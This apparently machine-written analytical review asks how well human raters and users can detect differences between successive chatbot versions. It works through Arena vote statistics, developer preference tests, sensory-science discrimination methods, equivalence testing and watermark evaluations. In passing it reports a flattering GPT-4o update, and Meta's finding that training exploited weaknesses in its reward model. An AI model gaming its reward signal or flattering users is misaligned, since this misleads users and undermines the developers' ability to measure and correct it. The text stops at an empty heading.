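Some users could notice the first fault much more easily than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so one person could get several poor answers in a row while another got none. A rater who sees only one pair of answers cannot notice such a pattern. But complaints about AI services are common, and some of those from early August, when the fault affected fewer than one request in a hundred, may have been unrelated to it.

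Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published in April, it traced complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's pause, with a bug that repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
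| An instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | A later test showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

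The three changes support the view to different degrees. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning slightly lowered intelligence, and the company had accepted that in return for faster answers, so users mainly corrected its judgement of what they wanted. The deletion bug is a better example of a fault that votes would miss, because it appeared only after a user had left a session for more than an hour and come back. A vote on two answers to a fresh prompt could not have revealed it. The instruction to keep messages short had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of tests.

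Experience with the model was not enough to find these faults. Anthropic's employees presumably knew Claude Code well, but many used a different build from the public one. An internal experiment and a display change also helped hide the deletion bug. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the public build.

In both cases, the tests that failed to catch the problem were mostly automatic. Anthropic describes its usual checks as benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and does not mention side-by-side votes. Both cases therefore show that users can notice what a developer's tests miss, but only the GPT-4o update shows this for a test of users' preferences.

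A vague complaint can also lead to a precise finding about something else. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company then looked for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A reader who sees "goblin" in one answer has no reason to object, so the change is visible only to someone who reads many answers or counts the words.

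Other investigations have been less conclusive. The team behind OpenAI's programming tool Codex looked into complaints that the tool was getting worse and found no single large fault (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). It attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

Companies have more reason to publish an investigation that found a fault than one that found nothing, so these cases do not show how often complaints are justified.

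### Complaints about models that have not changed

Users may also report a decline that did not happen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in the public Arena log that Bakshi and colleagues also used. They kept only votes between models with fixed versions, either dated releases such as gpt-4-0613 or models with published parameters. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. Arena votes are blind, so a model's reputation could not influence them.

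Chen and colleagues treat a vote of "both are bad" as a sign that neither answer reached the voter's standard. If q_A and q_B are the qualities that the voter perceives in the two answers and r is the standard, the voter rejects both when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

More rejections of the same two models can mean that r has risen or that voters now look more closely and notice more flaws. They can also mean that the answers really are worse, perhaps because people ask harder questions. To follow the change over time, the researchers fitted

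share of "both are bad" = α_pair + β × months

Each pair has its own α, which accounts for how good the two models are, so the slope β is estimated only from changes in the verdicts on the same pair.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs of models that had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Meanwhile, the models on Arena improved so much that an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across the whole site, people rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

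Preferences between models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won an average of 66.5% of decisive votes, with no upward or downward trend.

To find out whether the voters or something else had changed, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on different parts of the data:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| All fixed pairs | 1.71 |
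| The same, adjusted for prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods when the voting page did not change | 1.03 |
| The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

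Most of the rise remained after adjusting for the prompts' language, length, topic and seven measures of difficulty, and most of it also remained on easy prompts, so harder questions were probably not the main cause. The results for individual voters make it unlikely that a more critical audience had simply replaced the old one. Later newcomers were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote, so they may have formed higher standards elsewhere.

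### How far the study reaches

The log contains no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare verdicts on identical questions. People who learn what chatbots can do may ask for more in ways that the recorded measures miss, and this would affect all models and all voters alike. By one calculation, the unrecorded features of prompts would need 36 times the influence of the recorded ones to account for the whole rise, but only 2.7 times under a less favourable assumption about how far prompts explain votes. A subset of frequently repeated prompts showed a rise of 1.61 points, but the standard error was 0.96, so the result is also compatible with no rise.

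A fixed model can also give worse answers if the company changes how it runs the model, as Anthropic's faults in 2025 showed. Only 8 of the 40 models checked kept a stable answer length. However, 17 of 18 frequently judged models showed a significant rise. Subtracting the monthly drift estimated from other models' pairs reduced the average rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. Faults at individual companies would be unlikely to produce a pattern shared by so many models.

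The voter identifiers are another weakness, because they come from network addresses and may count several people in an office as one voter. It is also unclear from the data whether experienced users have higher standards or read more closely, and the data don't record which other AI systems each person had used. The researchers' explanation, that better models elsewhere raised people's expectations, is plausible but untested.

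The finding of steady preferences is limited evidence about closely matched versions. Chen and colleagues tested only pairs at least 20 Elo points apart, which excludes the closest ones. The interval for the change over the 7.4 months of 2024 runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points, and a late update to a model may shift its win rate by less than that. The result is also an average, so opposite shifts in different pairs could have cancelled out. In 2023, when there were far fewer votes, the stronger model's share did fall, at one point by more than nine percentage points.

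Close comparisons also need more votes as "both are bad" votes increase, because those votes replace decisive ones. At the average share of decisive votes in 2024, a test that needs 1,050 decisive votes takes about 1,650 votes in total. If that share fell by ten percentage points, which took about five months at that year's pace, the same test would take about 1,960.

### Telling a real decline from a higher standard

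A developer who sees more complaints this month than last cannot tell from the total whether the model or its users have changed. If the share of rejected pairs rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, it would be about ten points higher after six months, even though neither model had changed.

The timing of complaints supports this view, since a slow rise in standards would not produce an outcry within two days of a launch. But it is not conclusive, because Chen and colleagues also found that rejections of unchanged pairs jumped suddenly, by 5.0 points when GPT-4o joined Arena in May 2024 and by 8.7 points during a surge in traffic that August.

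Side-by-side votes handle this problem well because users with higher standards apply them to both versions. A live A/B test has a similar advantage if the two groups use their versions over the same period, but a comparison of this month's thumbs-down rate with last spring's lacks it. To keep a baseline, a developer can leave the old version running for a small random group of users and compare their complaints with those of users on the new version.

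Long-term users see things that a vote on two answers leaves out, such as how a model behaves late in a session or how often it repeats a phrase. But their impressions lack the safeguards of a blind vote. They usually know which version they are using, compare it with their memory of the old one, and may have read other people's complaints.

An impression is therefore most useful when it helps the developer decide what to measure. When OpenAI's testers said the new model felt off, the company could have shown raters pairs of answers, one from each version, and asked which was more flattering instead of which they preferred. If raters had picked the new version as more flattering 65% of the time, about 114 judgments would have been enough to detect the change with 90% power, though the same raters might still have preferred the new version.

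## How small a difference developers' own tests have resolved

Developers have compared neighbouring versions far more often than outsiders have, so their tests should show how small a difference people can detect. In side-by-side tests with a known number of votes, the smallest differences developers have published are win rates of 53–56%, and those tests were barely large enough to detect them. Live tests on large groups of users have detected smaller differences, but in how much people use a chatbot rather than in which answer they prefer.

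### Anthropic's early comparisons

When contractors compared answers from Askell and colleagues' models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, they preferred the larger model 55% of the time. The two models' scores were nearly equal, but those scores also drew on votes against smaller models, where the two did about equally well. The 13-billion model beat the smallest one 87% of the time, and the 52-billion model beat it 84% of the time. Askell and colleagues took the nearly equal scores to show how well trained and capable raters must be to see differences between large models.

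The small number of votes could explain the flat scores as well as the raters could. The study collected about 6,000 votes on 14 pairs of models, or roughly 430 per pair if they were evenly spread, though the larger models received somewhat more. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes about 785 votes. With 430, the 95% interval extends 4.7 points either way, so the interval around a 55% win rate barely excludes 50%. Each conversation also supplied three to five votes. If each supplied four, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, 430 votes would carry as much information as about 330 independent votes, and the interval would include 50%.

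In four of the pairs, the two models were nearly identical. At both sizes, the researchers compared a model given a prompt of 14 example conversations with a copy trained to imitate the prompt's effect, and with the same model given a prompt of one conversation. The full prompt won 54% of votes against the imitating copy at both sizes. Against the short prompt, it won 56% at the smaller size and 53% at the larger. Only the 56% result would be significant alone. But across all four pairs, the full prompt won just over 54% of roughly 1,700 votes. That is about three standard errors from an even split, after the same discount for votes within a conversation, so the contractors as a group did notice changes to the prompt.

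Anthropic next had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a single training run. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the workers' ratings of the model rose considerably during training. They also compared two runs with the same settings and the same amount of data, about 44,000 human choices each. One run learned only from choices between early models' answers, and the other learned from an even mix that included newer models' answers. The workers clearly preferred the run trained on the mix. The published curves show large gains over the starting model, but it is hard to tell from them how well the workers distinguished one snapshot from the next.

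The raters' disagreement limited what these tests could resolve. On about 320 examples, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and everyone independently picks it with probability q. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 63% when q is about 75.5%. If a new version gives the better answer on 60% of prompts, its win rate with such raters is

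0.6 × 0.755 + 0.4 × 0.245 ≈ 55%

Such disagreement therefore quadruples the number of votes needed. Part of it may be a difference in taste, in which case neither answer is simply better and the calculation does not apply. The number of people voting matters too. Bai and colleagues note that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of their data at one stage. If each worker's votes had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, those 20 people could supply no more information than 200 independent votes, however many they cast. That is enough to detect a win rate of about 60%.

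Later studies also tracked human ratings over training, but the changes they measured were often large. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), human evaluators' scores for helpfulness and harmlessness rose over three rounds of training. The difference was easy to see, since the share of harmful responses on the study's test prompts fell from 53% for the starting model to 2.45% after the third round.

### What a whole generation is worth

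Companies sometimes publish preference rates when they release a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 57.0% or 63.2% of queries, depending on the class of query, as Willison noted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.5 therefore lost about four comparisons in ten, although OpenAI presented it as a clear advance.

Programmers have reported stronger preferences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, Claude Code users in early testing preferred that model to its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, roughly 70% of the time. Rowe (2026), in *Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6*, quotes another Anthropic figure, a 59% preference over Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the company's more expensive line. Programming may reveal differences that everyday questions do not, but these users had also chosen to try a new model early and may not be typical.

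These rates give a rough idea of what to expect from a minor update. Suppose a generation consists of ten equal updates, each contributing a tenth of the total log odds:

| Win rate of the new generation | Win rate of each update | Decisive votes to detect one update, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 50.7% | about 39,500 |
| 63.2% | 51.4% | about 10,700 |
| 70% | 52.1% | about 4,400 |

Real updates differ in how much they improve the model. If one of ten brings most of the improvement, the other nine will be even harder to detect than the table suggests.

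### Successive versions at Meta

Meta has published the closest thing to a record of how neighbouring versions compare. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven appeared between March and July 2024, two to five weeks apart. To test each new version, annotators chatted with a character and chose between the old and new versions' answers at every turn. The software then continued the conversation with one of the two answers, picked at random, so that the history would not favour either version.

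The new version won 51.3%, 50.4%, 50.2%, 52.0%, 51.3% and 52.5% of these comparisons, about what the ten-update calculation predicts. Nie and colleagues see the six results as confirming steady progress, but they do not publish the number of votes. Detecting the largest margin with 80% power takes about 3,100 decisive votes, and detecting the smallest takes about 490,000.

The six results are more convincing together than individually. If every pair had been evenly matched, all six new versions would have come out ahead only 1 time in 64. However, Meta chose each version from several candidates and used human comparisons in the evaluation, so it probably selected for good results to some extent.

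In Meta's tests, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7, which implies that version 7 would beat version 2 about 57.8% of the time. Adding the log odds from the five direct comparisons between successive versions gives 56.4%. The two estimates come from different votes and agree well, so the accumulated improvement was probably real. Single steps are less certain. For example, version 3 narrowly beat version 2 in direct votes but did slightly worse against GPT-4o (37.4% versus 38.5%).

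The table below lists the win rates that developers have published. The vote figures for Askell and colleagues are estimates based on an even spread of votes over the 14 pairs.

| Preferred version and its rival | Raters | Votes | Win rate | 95% interval | Detectable at that size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion over 13 billion parameters, Askell and colleagues | Contractors | about 430 | 55% | 50–60% | Barely; 80% power takes about 785 |
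| Full prompt over imitating copy, both sizes | Contractors | about 430 each | 54% | 49–59% | Not alone; takes about 1,200 |
| Full prompt over short prompt, 13 billion | Contractors | about 430 | 56% | 51–61% | Barely; takes about 540 |
| Full prompt over short prompt, 52 billion | Contractors | about 430 | 53% | 48–58% | Not alone; takes about 2,200 |
| Each of versions 2 to 7 over the one before, Nie and colleagues | Annotators | Not published | 50.2–52.5% | Not published | Unknown; takes 3,100 to 490,000 |
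| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, OpenAI | Testers | Not given with the figures | 56.8–63.2% | Not given with the figures | Unknown; takes about 110 to 420 |
| Sonnet 4.6 over Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | Claude Code users | Not given with the figure | roughly 70% | Not given with the figure | Unknown; takes about 50 |

### Finer differences in live tests

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested each new version on live users for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and depth, the average use among people who used the characters. The lift is the percentage by which the new version's group exceeded the other group.

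| Version | Lift in breadth, % (95% interval) | Lift in depth, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| 13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
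| 15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

The most precise of these tests, for version 12, could have detected a lift in breadth of about 0.6% with 80% power. If people in the old version's group were active on two days a week on average, that would be one extra active day a week for every 80 users or so. Only version 8 showed no detectable difference from its predecessor on either measure. (Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions had a positive lift in both breadth and depth. Their figures support this for each measure separately, but the exceptions are different versions, so only six were positive on both.)

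A difference in use is not necessarily a difference in quality. People may spend longer with a character because they enjoy it or because it takes more messages to get what they want. Depth also leaves out people who never used the characters that week, and a new version can change who those people are. If it drives away light users, average use among the rest will rise even if nobody uses the characters more.

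Meta also tested single changes to the training. Two models started from the same checkpoint and used the same data but different formulas for reinforcement learning, which makes them about as closely matched as two versions can be. One had 1.52% more breadth than the other. Nie and colleagues publish no interval for this result. The difference would be clear if the test was as precise as the version 12 test, but could easily be chance if it was only as precise as the version 14 test.

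Training a model for a specific job can produce much larger effects. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a seven-day live test of Google's Gemini against a copy fine-tuned for a company's own software. The share of accepted code that remained in programmers' final submissions was 16.80% higher with the fine-tuned copy. Programmers given ordinary Gemini complained that it felt less capable, although they saw no answers from the fine-tuned copy. Ordinary Gemini also needed many more turns to apply the company's internal build rules correctly, a problem these programmers would have run into repeatedly.

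### Thresholds in machine translation

Machine translation has a similar problem. Researchers often publish small gains on automatic metrics, which score a system's translations, and readers have to guess whether people would notice the difference. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) uses a large collection of human judgments on pairs of translation systems to calculate how often, for a given gap in metric score, the higher-scoring system is also the one people judged better. It then uses these rates to set thresholds for popular metrics, so that a gap on one metric can be converted into an equally reliable gap on another.

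The study recommends this rate of agreement over p-values because it stays stable as the test set grows. With enough sentences, even a tiny gap in metric score becomes statistically significant, but people are no more likely to agree with it. The study describes its thresholds in terms of people's ability to perceive differences, but they apply to pooled judgments of whole systems, so a single reader could miss a difference that shows up in the pooled results. Low agreement may reflect a poor metric as well as a small difference.

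A chatbot developer could draw up a similar scale from its own past updates, and Meta's results suggest this would be worthwhile. Meta estimated each new version's win rate with a reward model, which is trained to predict people's choices. For versions 2 to 7, the reward model always correctly predicted which version annotators would prefer, but the predicted margin averaged 6.3 percentage points and the actual margin only 1.3. A developer who planned a human test around the predicted margin would collect about one twenty-fourth of the votes it needed.

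The scale can also become unreliable when developers train a model to score well on the metric. One of Meta's reward models predicted a 70.7% win rate for version 12, the highest prediction in the series, but in the live test breadth did not rise and depth fell. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model. They now treat a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning.

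### Results that stay private

Developers seldom publish the number of votes behind a preference rate, its uncertainty interval, or a list of the tests that found no clear preference. Meta's account is unusually open because it includes versions that failed to improve and gives uncertainty intervals for the live tests. But it leaves out the candidates that never became numbered versions.

Research papers sometimes report ties. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated snapshots of models during training for *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), as they had for *Constitutional AI* (2022). One model, trained purely on feedback from another AI system, was as harmless by their ratings after 250 training steps as an established comparison model. With further training it became less helpful, and its harmlessness ratings also fell because the workers were told to mark down evasive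 answers. The match at 250 steps was one point on a curve, not a planned test of whether the two models were equal.

Companies have reason to publish wins and keep ties private, which makes a typical update look more noticeable than it is. They may also leave out small differences they have detected. A company that used 20,000 votes to establish a 51% win rate would have little reason to put it in a release note, since readers would take it for a tie. The scarcity of published results near 51% is therefore weak evidence that people cannot tell such similar versions apart.

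## Whether an even result shows that two versions behave alike

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 decisive votes and each version wins half. The 95% interval extends only 0.3 percentage points either way, so a shortage of votes can't explain the result. The two versions may still behave differently, because each vote records which answer a person likes better, not whether the person saw a difference, and the votes cover only the prompts in the test.

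### Preferences that cancel

A more cautious version might win 60% of votes on medical questions but only 40% on requests for stories. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, its overall win rate is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%

and no number of votes will move the total away from 50%. Opposite tastes among readers have the same effect.

Food companies have long dealt with this problem because they often change recipes and need to know whether customers will notice. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, has one for paired preference tests. According to its scope, the method does not address whether people perceive two samples as different.

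Decisive votes also don't prove that people perceived a difference between two products. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave consumers pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies, including "placebo" pairs of identical samples. Most consumers reported a preference between the identical samples, although they could have answered "no preference". Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, describe this effect as well established and develop statistical tests that compare real pairs with placebo pairs.

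A developer can test whether opposite preferences are cancelling out. If the developer knows which prompts to separate, as in the medical example, 196 decisive votes on each kind are enough to detect the 60% and the 40% with 80% power. Otherwise, the developer can collect several votes on each prompt, with new answers from both versions each time, and check whether votes on the same prompt agree more often than chance. If every prompt has a 60–40 split in one direction or the other, ten votes on each of about 130 prompts are enough to detect this agreement with the same power. To detect opposite tastes among readers, the developer can group the votes by reader instead of by prompt.

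Public votes provide little evidence on how often wins on some prompts cancel losses on others. Lee reports that win rates vary more between prompts in Arena (median variance 0.102) than in MT-bench (0.066). But almost every Arena prompt has only one vote per pair of models, so the win rate on that prompt is either 0 or 1. A model with the same 88.5% chance of winning on every prompt would also show a variance of 0.102.

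### Tests of whether people can tell

Sensory scientists measure discrimination with separate tests. They express the size of a perceived difference as d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the average impressions of two products divided by the standard deviation of the noise, or (s_A − s_B)/σ in the notation of Thurstone's model. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010) explain in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* that d′ lets researchers compare results from tests with different chances of guessing correctly.

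| Test | What the reader of chatbot answers would do | Correct by guessing | Correct when d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional choice | Pick which of two answers has more of a named quality, such as caution | 50% | 76% |
| ABX | Read an answer from A and one from B, then decide which version wrote a third answer, X | 50% | 58% |
| Triangle | Read three answers, two from one version and one from the other, and find the odd one | 33% | 42% |
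| Same–different | Decide whether two answers came from one version or from two | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |

The 76% comes from Wichchukit and O'Mahony. If the reader compares the answers along a single quality, Thurstone's model gives 58% when the reader picks the closest match and 42% when the reader picks the most distant answer.

Speech researchers use ABX to find out which sounds listeners can distinguish. In the version that *Perceptimatic* (2020) describes, participants hear three sounds in a row and decide whether the third is more like the first or the second. The triangle test was first used on whisky and beer, according to *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques*. Testers randomise the samples across all six orders, from AAB to BBA, so that position doesn't reveal which sample is the odd one out.

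Same–different results are harder to interpret because people vary in how large a difference has to be before they report it. Wichchukit and O'Mahony compare this threshold to a yardstick whose length varies from person to person and from day to day. Two readers may perceive the same thing, yet one answers "same" and the other "different". The tester therefore has to include pairs from a single version and compare how often readers answer "different" for those and for mixed pairs. If the rates are 78% and 80% respectively, detecting the two-point gap with 80% power takes about 13,000 judgments, half on each kind of pair.

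For small differences along one quality, a direct test of discrimination is far less sensitive than a preference vote. When d′ is 1, a directional choice takes about 27 judgments to detect the difference with 80% power, while the triangle test takes about 250. If 55% of readers make the correct directional choice, the triangle test produces only 33.6% correct answers, and distinguishing that from guessing takes roughly 200,000 judgments, compared with 785 for the directional choice. A reader in a triangle test doesn't know which quality to look for and can easily pick an answer that is unusual for some other reason.

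The triangle test is more useful when preferences cancel or when nobody knows what an update changed. In the example with medical questions and stories, a triangle test on all the prompts would need about 12,500 judgments to find the difference between the versions if the difference in appeal were the only clue, but an overall preference vote would never find it.

No published study seems to have run a triangle, ABX or same–different test with human readers on two versions of a language model. The nearest equivalent is an automatic test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether text from two models comes from the same probability distribution. The researchers tried it on models that had been compressed, watermarked, trained further or replaced altogether. In each simulation, the models continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, with at most 50 tokens (words or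 pieces of words) per continuation. Such a test can detect patterns that no reader would notice, so a positive result shows that the outputs differ, but not that the difference matters to anyone.

### Two answers from one version also differ

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a single version will give different answers to the same prompt. If a tester shows one answer from each version, the reader may notice a difference that the update did not cause.

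*A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that a triangle test cannot isolate the effect of a design change if the products also vary for other reasons, such as different raw materials or uneven samples. This problem is worse for chatbots, because two answers from the same chatbot may differ in length, structure and even conclusion, while two spoonfuls from one well-stirred pot taste nearly the same.

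In a triangle test, all three answers must be generated separately, two by one version and one by the other. If two were copies of the same text, the reader could find the odd one by comparing the words, and could do so just as easily if all the texts came from a single version. With separate answers, the differences between answers from the same version act as noise, which is one reason to expect d′ to be small for neighbouring checkpoints.

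A better design shows several answers from each version. If a reader could average the impressions of k answers perfectly, d′ would grow by a factor of √k. A reader who chooses in the correct direction 55% of the time with single answers would do so about 65% of the time with ten answers from each version. The test would then need about 83 judgments instead of 785, but each would require ten times as much reading, so the total reading would hardly change. The benefit is that each reader becomes better at telling the versions apart, much as a regular user might.

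Showing voters labelled examples of both versions beforehand may also help. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe an experiment with six margarines in which panellists had to recognise one among the others. They did better after tasting all six in advance than after tasting only the target, even though they could taste the target again during the test.

Every design needs a control that compares one version with itself. If readers see a difference between two answers from the old version as often as they see one between an old answer and a new answer, they are responding to random variation between answers.

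### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the versions are equal, whereas an equivalence test measures the evidence against the assumption that they differ by at least some limit. The developer has to choose that limit before seeing the votes.

Suppose the limit is two percentage points. The developer runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a win rate of 48% or less and the other to reject a win rate of 52% or more, and both must succeed. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the win rate lies entirely between 48% and 52%.

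If the true win rate is 50%, the test succeeds 90% of the time when the limit Δ is 3.29 standard errors from the centre. One standard error is 1/(2√n), so

n = 3.29² / (4Δ²) ≈ 2.71 / Δ²

For a limit of two points, that is about 6,800 decisive votes.

| Accepted range | Decisive votes if the truth is 50% | All votes if 44% are ties | Decisive votes if the truth is 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49–51% | about 27,100 | about 48,300 | Cannot succeed reliably |
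| 48–52% | about 6,800 | about 12,100 | about 21,400 |
| 47–53% | about 3,000 | about 5,400 | about 5,400 |
| 45–55% | about 1,080 | about 1,930 | about 1,340 |

For the developer with 510 wins in 1,000 votes, the 90% interval for the win rate is 48.4% to 53.6%. The developer can claim that the versions are equivalent within five points, if they chose that margin in advance, but not within two. A version can also be significantly better than its rival and still equivalent to it within two points, as when it wins 51% of 20,000 votes.

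Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) report a rare equivalence test of this kind in *TextSeal*. They work on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words that let software recognise the text later. Three annotators compared each of 6,000 pairs of answers, one watermarked and one plain, in five languages. By majority vote, the watermarked answer won 643 times, the plain answer won 620 times, and 4,737 pairs (79%) ended in a tie.

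The researchers set a limit of five points on the difference between the two versions' shares of all pairs, including ties. The observed difference was 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to +1.4, well within the limit. Four of the five languages also passed when tested separately, but Arabic narrowly failed.

This limit is looser than a five-point limit on the win rate, because only 21% of the pairs had a winner. A version could win 13% of all pairs and lose 8%, a win rate of about 62% in decisive votes, and only just reach the limit. A developer might reasonably accept that, but it is a weak standard for calling a change imperceptible. The 90% interval for the win rate in decisive votes runs from 48.6% to 53.2%, which would pass a limit of four points from 50% but not three.

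Sander and colleagues treat ties as direct evidence that annotators could not distinguish the answers, but the options for a tie were "both equally good" and "both equally bad", and people can choose either for two answers that are plainly different. The ties also include 706 pairs on which the three annotators gave three different verdicts.

The two versions may also have differed in their hidden reasoning, which annotators who compared only the finished answers could not have seen. The watermarked version used an average of 240 tokens to reason before answering, compared with 207 for the plain one. Sander and colleagues attribute this to random sampling. That may be right, but the watermarked version reasoned longer in all five languages, and by chance all five differences would go in the same direction only one time in 16.

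### Twenty million responses in Gemini

The largest published comparison of two nearly identical versions also concerns a watermark. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. To choose the next token, the software draws candidates from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. Pseudo-random scores, which depend on a secret key and the preceding tokens, decide each match. With two candidates per match, every token keeps its original probability on average, so the watermark should not make answers better or worse.

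Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was significant.

The number of responses makes the test look more precise than it was, because most people never rate an answer. Dathathri and colleagues calculated the rates from the ratings they received, but they don't give the number of ratings in the article. If people rated 1% of the responses, each model had about 100,000 ratings, and the 95% interval for the difference would extend up to 0.4 points either way. Even if people had rated every response, it could have extended 0.04 points. The observed differences are therefore smaller than the test could resolve.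 (The article also leaves the denominator unclear. If each rate were a share of one model's own ratings, the two rates would add up to 100% and would differ by the same amount.)

An interval of 0.4 points would still be strong evidence that average approval hardly changed. But people rated single responses without seeing the other version's answer, and higher ratings from some people can offset lower ratings from others, just as opposing votes can. Google also randomised queries rather than users, so one person could receive answers from both models in the same week. Such a test could not show how people react to using one version for months.

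A smaller side-by-side test used 3,000 questions and Gemma 7B, a model with published parameters. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers on five aspects of quality, and the researchers found no significant difference on any of them. Even with no ties, a test with 3,000 votes would reliably detect only a win rate of about 52.6% or more.

Votes on single answers can also miss changes caused by a watermark. An older method, Gumbel-max, preserves the probability of each token on average but uses the secret key instead of choosing tokens at random. As Sander and colleagues explain, the model then always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Apart from occasional repetitive loops, its answers should do as well as unwatermarked ones in a side-by-side vote. But a user who asks for a second attempt will get the same text and notice the difference immediately. SynthID-Text has a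 weaker form of this effect. The configuration that Dathathri and colleagues tested somewhat reduces the variety between responses.

### Faults in one conversation out of a thousand

Suppose the new version insults the user in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and otherwise behaves like the old one. A test with 500 votes shows 500 of its answers. The probability that none contains an insult is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

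In most such tests, therefore, no rater would see the fault at all.

A much larger test would include it, but the win rate would barely change. Even if every rater who saw an insult voted for the old version, the new version's win rate would fall from 50% to 0% on only a thousandth of the prompts. The overall change would be

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 8 million decisive votes.

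The fault is far easier to find by reading the answers. There is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 conversations contains an insult, and the developer may need to see only one to notice the fault.

| Frequency of the fault | Chance that 500 votes miss it | Largest effect on the win rate | Votes to detect that effect, 80% power | Conversations for a 95% chance of one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
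| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 0.5 points | about 78,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 0.05 points | about 8 million | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.005 points | about 780 million | about 30,000 |

If a fault is ten times rarer, finding one example takes ten times as many conversations, but detecting the fault from the vote totals takes a hundred times as many votes. It therefore makes sense to ask raters to report anything alarming as well as vote, and to read every report.

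Reading conversations works best for finding faults that the old version never has. If the old version insults users in 1 of 1,000 conversations and the new one in 2 of 1,000, a few examples can't show that the new version is worse. The developer has to compare the rates, which takes about 23,500 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A test that finds no faults can also miss a fairly common one. If 500 conversations contain no insults, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. At that rate, about 6,000 of a chatbot's million daily conversations would contain an insult. Readers can easily recognise an insult, but they may not report an invented legal citation because it can look sound.

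### Changes in a model's values

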